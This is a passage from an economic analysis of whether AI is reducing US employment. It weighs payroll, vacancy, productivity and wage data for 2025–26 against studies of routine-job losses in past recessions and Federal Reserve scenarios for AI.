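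The shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which puts the level at that time at 32.6 million. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, or about 3.6% if total payrolls are now 160 million. These figures allow some alternatives:

| Baseline | Expected white-collar jobs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
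| Growth half a point a year slower since 2019 | 32.2 million | 0.3 million |
| No growth since April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Same growth as other jobs since April 2023 | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

The second row is plausible because the labour force has nearly stopped growing, while the 2005–19 path assumes continued growth. The starting date of the last two rows, April 2023, is a problem because it came soon after the hiring boom. If 2% of white-collar jobs were surplus then, cutting them would account for 650,000 of the 700,000 lost since.

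The report also found that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries with widespread AI use, but barely changed across the broader economy. That average also includes the boom years, but the comparison with the broader economy makes this somewhat better evidence than the headline number.

### Why a gap is not a national job loss

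Multiplying the 19% gap by the number of exposed young workers does not give the number of jobs lost to AI. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the 2022 ADP sample, about 570 were in the two most exposed quintiles. With 10% growth there would now be 627 such jobs, but there are only 507, a shortfall of 120. Total employment in the age group fell by only 19, because the other jobs grew.

Some of the growth in unexposed jobs may come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed ones. Suppose there are 100 exposed and 100 unexposed jobs, and AI leads employers to fill ten fewer exposed ones. If the ten applicants all find unexposed work instead, nobody is out of work, and the totals become 90 and 110. Exposed employment is then 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with unexposed employment.

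More generally, let a be AI's effect on exposed jobs, b its effect on unexposed jobs, and s the share of jobs that are exposed. Then

measured gap = a − b

total effect = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With s at 57%, very different outcomes produce the same gap:

| Effect on exposed jobs (a) | Effect on other jobs (b) | Measured gap | Effect on total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 0% | −20 points | −11.4% |
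| −8.6% | +11.4% | −20 points | 0% |
| −25% | −5% | −20 points | −16.4% |

The study design can't distinguish these rows because it uses unexposed jobs to estimate what would have happened without AI. The industry measures of reallocation discussed earlier have the same problem because they also measure differences between groups.

The value of b probably isn't zero. If AI makes contracts cheaper to draft, a restaurant owner might spend the savings on a new kitchen, creating work for builders. Building data centres also creates jobs for electricians. Both effects widen the gap while adding jobs. But b could be negative if laid-off office workers stop eating out, and then the gap understates the job losses.

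### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, but SIEPR gives reasons to doubt them. Some companies are shedding staff they hired during the pandemic, and others want to free up cash for AI investment. In the second case, AI contributed to the layoffs because companies wanted to spend money on it, though it may not have done any of the workers' tasks. Managers also have an incentive to mention AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than weak sales.

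SIEPR cites press reports in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accuses technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI an excuse for layoffs at overstaffed companies. Both have a financial interest in AI and good reason to play down the job losses it causes, so their comments aren't neutral evidence either.

Surveys suggest smaller effects than the announcements do. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments hadn't yet changed headcount or improved productivity. These results are still consistent with the loss in the earlier detection example, 0.15% of payrolls in a year, because firms employing 5% of workers could cause a loss that size by cutting a net 3% of their jobs.

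An employer can count its dismissals, but to say how many jobs it lost to AI, it has to guess how many people it would have employed without AI. Company announcements also leave out jobs the company never advertised. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, a pattern that fits the payroll records.

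## When automation and recessions come together

Weak demand and automation can each lead to the other. A recession can push firms to adopt technology they had been putting off, and AI could cause a recession through lower wages or a collapse in AI investment. The tests so far don't allow for this, because they count evidence for one as evidence against the other.

### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

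Routine jobs, such as those of secretaries, bank tellers and machine operators, mostly involve following well-defined procedures. The work of managers, programmers and care workers is considered non-routine. Routine jobs fell from 56% of US employment in 1982 to 42% in 2017, and economists usually attribute the decline mainly to technology that can follow the same procedures.

Jaimovich and Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, later revised with data to 2017) found that routine employment declined in steps. Relative to the population aged 16 and over, it fell by about 25% between 1990 and 2017. About 88% of that fall came during the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 or within six months of them, although those months make up only about a fifth of the period.

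Routine jobs had always taken most of the losses in recessions. Before 1990, however, they came back. The table gives each recession by the year it ended, with employment again measured relative to population:

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1982 | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs' share of the recession's job losses | 97% | 97% | 145% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Months after the trough until total employment stopped falling | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
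| Months until total employment was back at its trough level | 16 | 10 | 4 | 31 | 55 | 76 |

The share for 1982 exceeds 100% because other jobs grew during that recession.

Jaimovich and Siu then calculated how the last three recoveries would have gone if routine employment had followed its earlier pattern. They replaced its path after each trough with the average path from the three earlier recoveries, scaled to match the losses in the first five months, and kept the actual figures for all other jobs. Total employment would then have stopped falling after 5, 5 and 7 months. It would have returned to its trough level within 10 months in the 1991 and 2001 recoveries and after 18 months in the 2009 recovery. When they changed the path of non-routine jobs instead, employment showed no clear recovery in any of the three cases.

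The decline of manufacturing explains only part of this pattern. Factories account for only 37% of the routine jobs lost. Even if manufacturing had recovered as it did after earlier recessions, employment would still have been below its trough level two years after the 2001 and 2009 recessions ended.

The calculation shows which jobs were missing from the recoveries, but not why. Routine jobs account for nearly all the job losses in any recession, so a recovery held back by weak demand would also be short of routine jobs. Jaimovich and Siu reply that output recovered about as quickly as before, regaining half its loss in nine months on average, compared with seven in the earlier recessions. But after a shallow recession, regaining half the loss doesn't take much growth. Gordon's figures show that output grew at little more than a third of its usual pace in the two years after the 1991 trough.

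The steps themselves are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose automation removes routine jobs at a steady one point a year for 28 years, and each of three recessions removes another 6.5 points, all of which come back later:

| Change in routine employment, points | Around recessions (70 months) | Rest of the time (266 months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady automation | −5.8 | −22.2 | −28.0 |
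| Ordinary cycle | −19.5 | +19.5 | 0 |
| Total | −25.3 | −2.7 | −28.0 |

About 90% of the loss falls around recessions, close to the real figure of 88%, even though automation never speeds up. Between recessions, returning jobs hide the steady loss to automation.

The timing of the rebounds somewhat favours Jaimovich and Siu. Cyclical jobs usually return in the first few years of a recovery, so in this example routine employment should rise after each recession and then decline during the rest of the expansion. In the data, routine employment rebounded slightly in the 1990s and then stayed flat, and it didn't recover at all after 2009.

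Routine jobs "disappeared" only relative to the population. The number of routine jobs per person fell by 25% between 1990 and 2017, but the population aged 16 and over grew by about 35%, so the United States had roughly as many routine jobs at the end as at the start. The total number of routine jobs therefore shows no long-term loss.

### Why firms might restructure in a slump

Reorganising work takes staff away from production, so a firm loses less output by doing it when orders are low. In the earlier factory example, a slump cut output from 100 units a month to 90, but the factory kept 96 of its 100 workers, so six had nothing to do.

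Suppose that installing new software and reorganising around it would occupy five workers for a year. In normal times, that would lose the factory five sales a month, or 60 over the year. If each sale brings in $10,000 after the cost of materials, the factory would lose $600,000, so it will put off the change if the software is worth only $500,000 after its purchase price. In the slump, idle workers can do the job without reducing sales, so the project becomes worthwhile. When orders recover, the factory no longer needs to replace the four people who left.

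Here the recession decides when the jobs go and the software decides that they don't come back.

A recession can also change the mix of firms by closing less productive ones, while more modern firms survive and take over their customers. In this explanation, which economists call Schumpeterian cleansing, the share of routine jobs falls even if no surviving firm changes how it works.

### Evidence from job advertisements

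Comparing cities over the same years helps separate a recession's effect from a steady national trend, because a trend that affects every city equally can't explain differences between them. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, made this comparison for the 2007–09 recession using a database of nearly all online job advertisements. Employers in harder-hit cities raised the skill requirements in their advertisements more than employers elsewhere.

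Employers probably did not raise their requirements only because more people were applying. If they had, they should have relaxed them as the job market improved, but the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, more than six years after the recession ended. Requirements also rose more in cities and firms where investment in equipment rose more. The effect was strongest in routine office work, where wages grew relative to those in other occupations. Employers would have had no reason to pay more if they were merely taking advantage of a larger pool of applicants.

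An earlier version of the study found that the change came both from firms asking more of new staff and from newer firms replacing older ones. Dutta writes in *Research Spotlight* that Hershbein and Kahn favour Schumpeterian cleansing as the explanation without committing to it.

The study is better evidence than the national steps that a recession can speed up restructuring. But job advertisements show what employers want from applicants, not how many jobs they have eliminated. The study also covers only one recession, and less affected cities may have made the same changes later. If so, the recession brought the changes forward without adding to the total.

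Even a change in timing matters to workers. Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's concern that when these changes bunch together in a recession, many workers find at once that their skills have lost value. If the changes were gradual, far fewer people would need to retrain in any one year.

### Why other countries look different

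Middle-skill jobs have declined across rich countries, so if technology explains jobless recoveries in the United States, other countries should have them too. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, looked for them after 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries in 17 countries.

Across the whole sample, growth in hours worked during recoveries was not significantly slower after 1985 than before, even though GDP growth in the first year of recovery was 1.1 percentage points slower. Graetz and Michaels then checked whether industries with more routine work had begun to recover more slowly than others. The table gives the change after 1985 in the growth of hours for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average, with standard errors in brackets:

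| Percentage points | First year of recovery | Second year of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 countries | −0.27 (0.30) | +0.19 (0.31) |
| United States | −2.01 (0.77) | −0.66 (0.92) |

The US figures fit Jaimovich and Siu's account, but the figures for all 17 countries don't. The 95% confidence interval for the first year across the 17 countries runs from about −0.9 to +0.4, which rules out an average effect as large as the American one. Industries more exposed to industrial robots also didn't recover more slowly than before.

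Graetz and Michaels also found that firms add computer equipment more slowly in recessions, as they do other capital. This counts against the idea that a slump is a good time to install technology. Idle staff are little help if a firm can't get credit to buy the equipment. Both findings can be true if firms mainly use a slump to reorganise around equipment they already own.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure a recovery. In their own test on 14 other countries, Jaimovich and Siu divided job growth in the first year of recovery by the jobs lost in the recession. Before 1990, countries regained 1.44 times their losses on average. After 1990, they lost another 0.73 times as much. Dividing by the loss adjusts for the severity of each recession, but it gives mild recessions a lot of weight. If employment falls 0.1% and then grows 0.5%, the ratio is 5, the same as for a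 2% fall followed by 10% growth.

Another difference is that Graetz and Michaels compared industries, while most routine jobs disappear within industries, as when a bank replaces clerks with analysts. Outside the United States, routine-intensive industries didn't have slower job growth in the long run after 1985, so the industry figures may leave out much of the decline in routine work there. Data on occupations could settle this, but Jaimovich and Siu note a lack of internationally comparable figures.

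It is also possible that technology matters only in combination with American conditions. Graetz and Michaels mention differences in how US firms adopt technology, the decline of unions, and longer unemployment benefits in recessions. Where unions or employment laws make dismissals expensive, firms may cut routine jobs slowly by not replacing people who leave. Automation would then remove as many jobs, but the losses would not be concentrated in recessions.

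The evidence that something changed is stronger within the United States. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* sorts occupations by how their employment moves over the business cycle instead of by their tasks. The two resulting groups roughly match routine and non-routine work, and both show a break in behaviour around 1990. Without that break, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the three later recessions. This supports Jaimovich and Siu's account of what happened, though the break could have causes other than technology.

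### A jobless recovery from technology alone

In MacDonald and Andolfatto's model, a technology that spreads slowly and unevenly can produce a jobless recovery without weak demand.

An economy has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year, and half of them work in offices. Every year, another tenth of the offices adopt software that lets them do the same work with 20% fewer people, so one of the 100 workers loses a job. That person needs a year to find and learn a job in another sector.

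| Year | Between jobs | Employed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 99 | 101 |
| 5 | 1 | 99 | 104 |
| 10 | 1 | 99 | 109 |
| 11 | 0 | 100 | 110 |

Employment falls by 1% and stays there for a decade while output grows about 1% a year. If every office had adopted the software at once, employment would have fallen by 10% and recovered a year later. Slow adoption therefore makes the job loss smaller but longer, and harder to see in payroll data.

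Total employment recovers even though the office jobs never return, so the permanence test can give different results for an occupation and the whole economy.

### Whether AI job losses are waiting for a recession

Goldman Sachs economists have applied the history of routine jobs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that two of them, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, predicted in October 2025 that AI's full effect on jobs might not appear until a recession. A year later, their colleague Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. He found that automation disrupts the job market little in a healthy economy and much more in downturns.

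If 9% of a labour force of 170 million were displaced, that would be about 15 million people. Spread evenly over an assumed ten years, it would be about 130,000 a month. That is more than six times the loss in the earlier detection example, but only 8% of the 1.6 million layoffs US employers now make each month. If 88% of the displacement came instead in a 30-month period around one recession, the monthly figure for that period would be about 450,000. These are gross figures. Total employment would fall by less, because many displaced workers would find other jobs.

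Briggs's evidence is that the share of Americans doing routine work fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and stayed lower afterwards. The early 1980s fit poorly because, by Jaimovich and Siu's count, routine jobs came back after that recession. Within two years, the median state that went through it had gained 1.4 times as many routine jobs as it had lost. Routine jobs' share of employment could still have stayed down because other jobs were growing faster, but that isn't permanent job loss. The 2020 recession is also a doubtful case, because the pandemic closed workplaces directly and changed where people work.

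That leaves the three recessions Jaimovich and Siu studied. Even if they count as independent trials, three out of three is weak support for a general rule. If the pattern occurred in only 37% of recessions, it would still appear three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). All three recessions also come from a single country, and Graetz and Michaels didn't find the pattern in a much larger sample.

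AI also threatens different jobs than earlier automation did. Jaimovich and Siu class programmers and financial analysts as non-routine, and non-routine employment fell only slightly in the recent recessions, by 1.1% before the 2009 trough. The history of bank tellers is therefore an uncertain guide to what would happen to programmers. If employment in skilled office work falls steeply in the next recession and stays down after output recovers, the ordinary business cycle will be a poor explanation, because employment in these jobs hasn't followed that pattern before.

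The prediction is hard to check before a recession. Goldman's economists expect a low layoff rate until then, but the rate would also be low if AI displaced few people. Lichtenberg cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects checking and supervising work to grow as AI takes over core tasks.

In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind during an expansion, so if AI caused that gap, it didn't need a recession to do so. In its outlook for 2027, Goldman projects that AI displacement will grow in later years, but it doesn't forecast a recession. A downturn seems more likely to add layoffs to an existing hiring slowdown than to start the displacement.

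### How AI could cause a slump

Causation can also run the other way. When a company replaces people with software, the displaced workers cut their spending, while the company's owners gain profits and usually spend a smaller part of them. Suppose one million people earning $60,000 each lose their jobs and all of those wages become profits. If workers cut spending by 90 cents for each dollar of lost pay and owners spend 30 cents of each extra dollar, total spending falls by $36 billion a year:

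$60 billion × (0.90 − 0.30) = $36 billion

That is about 0.1% of US GDP, too little to cause a recession. If AI displaced 15 million people at once and none of them found other work, the same calculation would give about 1.7% of GDP, enough for a serious downturn. Spread over ten years, it would be less than 0.2% a year, which a central bank could probably offset with lower interest rates. The risk from lost wages therefore depends mainly on how quickly people are displaced. It is also smaller if companies pass on their savings as lower prices, because their customers then have more to spend.

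The investment boom could cause a slump even if AI replaced nobody. On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh included this possibility in three scenarios that Fed staff had drawn up. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, and Warsh used that term throughout. Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, summarises the scenarios:

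| Scenario | Output growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| AI displaces workers | Above its long-run average | Above full-employment levels |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows | Rises |

In the last scenario reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), expected returns and share prices fall after heavy investment. Warsh said the economy would recover in time, but without the productivity gains.

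The size of such a bust can be roughly estimated. By early 2026, investment in computing equipment, software and research was adding about one percentage point to GDP growth, and that contribution would vanish if the investment merely stopped growing. The direct loss to US output would be smaller, because much of the equipment is imported and imports would slow too. A fall in share prices could matter more. If shares lost $10 trillion in value and households spent three cents less for each dollar they lost (both figures are assumptions), spending would drop by $300 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. By the Cleveland Fed's long-run estimate, each percentage point of output growth lost for a year adds about 0.27 points to the unemployment rate, or some 460,000 people. In recessions, unemployment usually rises by more than that for each point lost.

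Output growth would help distinguish the displacement scenario, in which it stays high, from the bust, in which it slows. But the economy could go through both. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, and companies could use the slump after a bust to reorganise around AI tools they already have. The economy would then get productivity gains that Warsh's bust scenario leaves out. Something similar happened after the technology-stock crash of 2000. Routine employment per person fell 6.2% in the two years around the trough of the 2001 recession and never recovered, while computers kept spreading. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh as saying that the scenarios were not forecasts and that some other outcome would probably prove more accurate.

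### Separating the trigger from the permanence

When a recession and automation work together, it no longer makes sense to ask what share of the job losses each one caused. Consider an insurer with 100 clerks, which would install new software only in a slump:

| Number of clerks | Software doesn't exist | Software exists |
|---|---|---|
| No recession | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest point of a recession | 90 | 75 |
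| After the recovery | 100 | 85 |

The insurer loses 25 clerks when it has both the recession and the software. It would have kept all 25 without the recession, and 15 of them without the software. The recession therefore seems to account for 100% of the loss and the software for 60%, a total of 160%. A method that divides job losses into a cyclical part and an automation part has to use an arbitrary rule to split the 15 jobs that were lost only because both happened.

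An analyst can still ask what triggered a loss and, separately, whether it is permanent. In the example the recession triggered the loss of all 25 jobs, and 15 of them are gone for good. The combinations look like this:

| | The job returns | The job doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| A fall in demand triggers the loss | A car plant lays people off and rehires them | An insurer installs software during a slump |
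| AI triggers the loss | A restaurant near a cancelled data centre loses customers for a while | A company replaces translators during a boom |

The trigger is easier to find early. If a firm's orders fell before it cut jobs, and firms with little exposure to AI were also cutting jobs, weak demand is the likely trigger. If sales were steady or rising and the cuts fell mainly on work that software had just become able to do, automation is more likely. An AI investment bust would look like any other fall in demand in these figures, so recognising one also requires knowing where the fall in spending began.

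Permanence takes longer to establish, because the analyst has to wait for orders to recover.

The distinction changes the policy argument that Barr and Cook made about structural job losses. Interest rate cuts after the recession wouldn't bring back the insurer's 15 clerks, but rate cuts early enough to prevent the recession would have saved their jobs, at least until the next slump.

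## The tests applied to the United States in 2025 and 2026

In late 2026 the United States had fast output growth, few new jobs and falling unemployment. The table compares the latest figures with those from about a year earlier.

| | Late 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annualised | 0.2% (fourth quarter) | 4.3% (third quarter 2026) |
| Payroll change in the month | +41,000 (November) | −6,000 (November 2026) |
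| Unemployment rate | 4.5% (November) | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Participation rate | 62.5% (November) | 61.8% (November 2026) |
| Rise in hourly pay over 12 months | 3.9% (November) | 3.0% (November 2026) |
| Average private workweek | 34.2 hours (October) | 34.4 hours (November 2026) |
| Job-openings rate | 4.0% (December) | 4.6% (October 2026) |

Weak demand, automation and a shortage of workers can each explain some of these rows but not all of them.

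### Checking the payroll figures

BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). BLS also lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, a combined cut of 78,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official series. The total of 135,000 quoted earlier from Econbrowser doesn't match the BLS figures.

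A single month's payroll estimate is weak evidence. BLS first estimated September's gain at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 a month later and then cut it to 3,000. BLS says a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the November survey isn't precise enough to distinguish a small loss from the gain forecasters expected.

Yearly averages can also be distorted by a single month. Kelly used an average of 48,000 jobs a month for the year to September 2026, which includes a loss of 140,000 in October 2025, when government jobs fell by 153,000 and private payrolls rose by 13,000. Once October 2025 drops out, the average rises to 67,000, the figure in J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), even though the September and October revisions were downward. The cut in government employment in October 2025 therefore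 accounts for about 13,000 a month of Kelly's shortfall.

Payrolls grew by 760,000 over the year to November 2026, or 63,000 a month. That gain is well outside the 12-month confidence interval of ±280,800, and the preliminary benchmark revision of −79,000 is too small to alter the conclusion that payrolls rose over the year. "Jobless" therefore describes 2025, when payrolls grew by about 10,000 a month, better than 2026.

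### Comparing job growth with what the economy needed

Estimates of break-even growth for late 2026 include 5,000 jobs a month in Murray and Vidangos's data and about 50,000 from Morgan Stanley. The St. Louis Fed's formula gives a higher number if one uses BLS's own population estimate, which rose by 128,000 in October:

128,000 × 0.619 × (1 − 0.041) × 0.979 ≈ 74,000 jobs a month

That may be too high, because BLS's population estimates can lag behind a fall in immigration. Actual growth of 63,000 a month is above the first two estimates and 11,000 below the third. A shortfall of that size would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points in a year, but the rate fell by half a point. This rules out a shortage of jobs large enough to raise measured unemployment.

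But the measured unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Gould noted in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment fell in November for the "wrong" reasons, because people left the labour force. The same is true of the whole year, when the share of the population with a job slipped from about 59.7% to 59.3% and the participation rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 1.9 million people.

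By the estimates used earlier, ageing explains only about 0.1 points of that fall. If participation had fallen by no more than that and the same number of people had been employed, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.0%, up from 4.5% a year earlier. But some of the fall may be statistical, because BLS applies new population controls from its January data, and participation dropped 0.3 points between December 2025 and January 2026. If the controls caused that whole drop, the same calculation gives an unemployment rate of about 4.5%, no lower than a year earlier.

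The prime-age employment rate was steady up to March 2026, so most of the people who left the labor force by then were probably under 25 or over 54. Some retired, and some may be young people who couldn't find a first job. The participation figures may therefore partly reflect weak demand or displacement that the unemployment rate doesn't show.

### Why this is not a growth recession

Output has been growing too fast for a growth recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. GDI grew 4.4%. Output had grown 2.2% in the second quarter. Murray and Vidangos put potential growth for 2026 at 1.4%, so output growth averaged more than twice its trend rate over the two quarters, while unemployment fell.

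The case for a growth recession was stronger a year earlier. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, when unemployment reached 4.5%. But these two quarters were too far apart to count as a sustained slowdown. Growth was 4% in the second quarter and 2.0% for the year as a whole.

Only large revisions could weaken this conclusion. Growth averaged about 3.2% over the last two quarters. To bring it down to 1.4%, BEA would have to remove about 0.9% of GDP from those six months alone. Its annual revisions average 0.7% in either direction, and they usually affect several years.

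A slowdown could also change the verdict, but the slowdown forecasters currently expect would not. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. Kelly expects growth of only 1.6% over the next four quarters, but that is still slightly above a trend of 1.4%.

The trend growth rate is the least certain part of the verdict. If AI has added a full point to potential growth, the trend is 2.4%, and Kelly's forecast for the year is 0.8 points below it. By the Cleveland Fed's estimate, that would raise unemployment by about 0.2 points. A mild growth recession could then begin while output is still growing at a rate that looks normal for 2026. The signs would be several consecutive quarters of below-trend growth, rising unemployment, and a falling employment rate among people aged 25 to 54.

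### Productivity and hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Reuters reported a revised figure of 2.4% after the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth. Up to the middle of the year, growth accounting attributed most of the productivity gain to more intensive use of existing staff and equipment, and the figures on working hours since then suggest that this continued.

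Total private hours rose 1.3% in the year to October, according to BLS. Nearly half of that increase came from the average workweek, which lengthened from 34.2 to 34.4 hours. Across about 135 million private jobs, the longer week supplied as much labour as roughly 800,000 extra workers. BLS rounds the workweek to a tenth of an hour, so the true figure could be anywhere from 400,000 to 1.2 million. Temporary agencies also added about 28,000 jobs between August and October.

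Longer hours and more agency staff fit delayed hiring or a shortage of workers better than automation. The rise in hours rules out a net fall in paid work across the economy, but automation could still have cut hours in particular jobs if growth elsewhere outweighed the loss.

Nor can the productivity figures yet distinguish a new trend from an upturn.

### Prices, wages and the labour share

Hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November, the slowest increase since May 2021. Carbonaro quotes Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, who compared this with inflation near 4%, which would mean real pay fell by almost 1%.

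High inflation doesn't fit either weak demand or automation, since both should lower it. An AI investment boom could explain it, as could supply problems unrelated to AI. Inflation may already be easing, since BEA's measure of consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1% in the third quarter. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) links to October data showing that the measure was still up 3.8% over 12 months.

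Growth in hourly pay has dropped by almost a percentage point in a year, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of workers. Hiring in lower-paid work could explain part of the slowdown, because it pulls down average pay. Couriers and messengers, for instance, added 71,000 jobs between February and October. But if AI were mainly keeping beginners out of work, the mix of jobs would shift toward higher-paid work and push average pay up.

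The labour share appears to be falling. In the first estimate for the third quarter, unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America. Prices across GDP rose at an annual rate of about 2.2% in the same estimate. The labour share therefore fell at an annual rate of roughly 2.9%, enough to lower a 60% share to about 59.6% in one quarter. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second.

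These figures rule out a simple labour shortage in which workers gain at employers' expense. But automation would produce this pattern, and so would an early upturn like the one in the factory example, where output recovered before hiring did.

### Vacancies, hiring and layoffs

Employers hired at a rate of 3.4% of payrolls in September and laid people off at a rate of 1%. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that both rates were unchanged in October. The job-openings rate rose to 4.6%, the highest since May 2024.

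Layoffs remain extremely rare. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, when the labour force was less than half its present size. In EconoTimes' *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969* (2026), Thomas Simons of the investment bank Jefferies warns that seasonal adjustment around Thanksgiving may have distorted the figure. The four-week average, which reduces that problem, was also low enough to rule out a wave of layoffs from any cause. It was 194,000, a multidecade low according to Brown's *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (2026).

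Between December 2025 and October 2026, vacancies rose and unemployment fell. Either a broad fall in demand or an economy-wide AI hiring freeze would have reduced vacancies and raised unemployment.

More vacancies have not led to more hiring. Employers made 5.37 million hires in October, 104,000 fewer than in September. The quits rate slipped to 2.1%. A shortage of workers would explain the gap between vacancies and hiring, because jobs would stay open longer, but workers usually feel confident enough to quit for better jobs when the labor market is tight.

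There was also a sign of weak demand in October. The number of people working part time because they couldn't get full-time hours rose by 339,000 to 4.8 million, and slack business conditions accounted for all of the increase. One month's change could easily reverse, but a continued rise across many occupations would point to a cyclical slowdown.

The permanence test has to wait, because there has been no recession since 2020 from which jobs could return.

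### Work exposed to AI

The payroll records discussed earlier show a gap between young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs. Industry figures for 2026 are mixed. The information industry lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October, and Zhao noted that insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row. But professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026.

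Openings also rose most in the white-collar fields that seem most vulnerable to AI, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Some of the finance increase is probably noise, because it implies that openings jumped from 281,000 to 443,000 in a single month, and demand for bankers rarely changes that fast.

These industries also employ many people whose work AI can't do. Professional and business services include cleaners, security guards and agency staff, and the division covering them provided 28,000 of the sector's 70,000 new jobs in October. Still, the figures rule out a general collapse in demand for office workers. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.6% in October. These figures are all compatible with a shortage of jobs for younger graduates.

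### AI is reducing hiring

The strongest claim that AI is the cause comes from the Burning Glass Institute and its partner RAISE US, who count about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. Goldman Sachs economists agree only in part. According to Lichtenberg, they call the current job market "low-hire, low-fire" and expect it to stay that way for another year before AI displacement has a larger effect. Morgan Stanley's Michael Gapen expects AI disruption and tighter Federal Reserve policy to keep hiring subdued in 2027.

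The best evidence for this reading is the gap among young workers, supported by job losses in information and insurance. This reading also fits rising profits, a falling labour share and low hiring with few layoffs.

The AI explanation fits the timing poorly. If AI were the main thing holding back total employment, job growth should have slowed as companies used it more. Instead, payroll growth rose from about 10,000 a month in 2025 to 71,000 a month in the first 11 months of 2026. AI investment and other spending may have created enough jobs to hide the losses, but then total payrolls provide no evidence of those losses. AI also does not easily explain longer working weeks or the rise in white-collar openings.

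### Workers are scarce

Kelly blames slow job growth mainly on the reversal of immigration policy. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, adds population ageing as a cause. He told Newsweek that other data "confirm a tightening job market", and he expects unemployment below 4% in 2027 if job growth continues on trend.

This is the best single explanation of how unemployment fell by half a percentage point with only 63,000 new jobs a month. It also fits the record-low jobless claims, longer hours and unfilled vacancies.

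Slowing pay is the biggest problem for the explanation that workers are scarce. One possible answer is that people often get their largest raises by changing jobs, and few are doing so. Carbonaro describes research by Indeed and Glassdoor that finds about 349,000 fewer quits a month than workers' dissatisfaction would predict. Pay could then grow slowly even if workers were scarce. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why workers would be afraid to change jobs if employers were short of staff. Scarcity also doesn't account for the full fall in participation or for output growth of 4.3%.

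### Demand is slowing behind AI investment

A third possibility is that AI spending has kept output growing while the rest of the economy weakens. Kelly's forecast is consistent with this: he blames past weak job growth on a shortage of workers, but expects output growth to slow to 1.6%. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be hiring less because of high interest rates and inflation. Goldman estimates that AI drove more than half of the growth in business investment in the first three quarters of 2026, and Gapen thinks AI spending is mostly supporting richer households while other consumers lead a slowdown.

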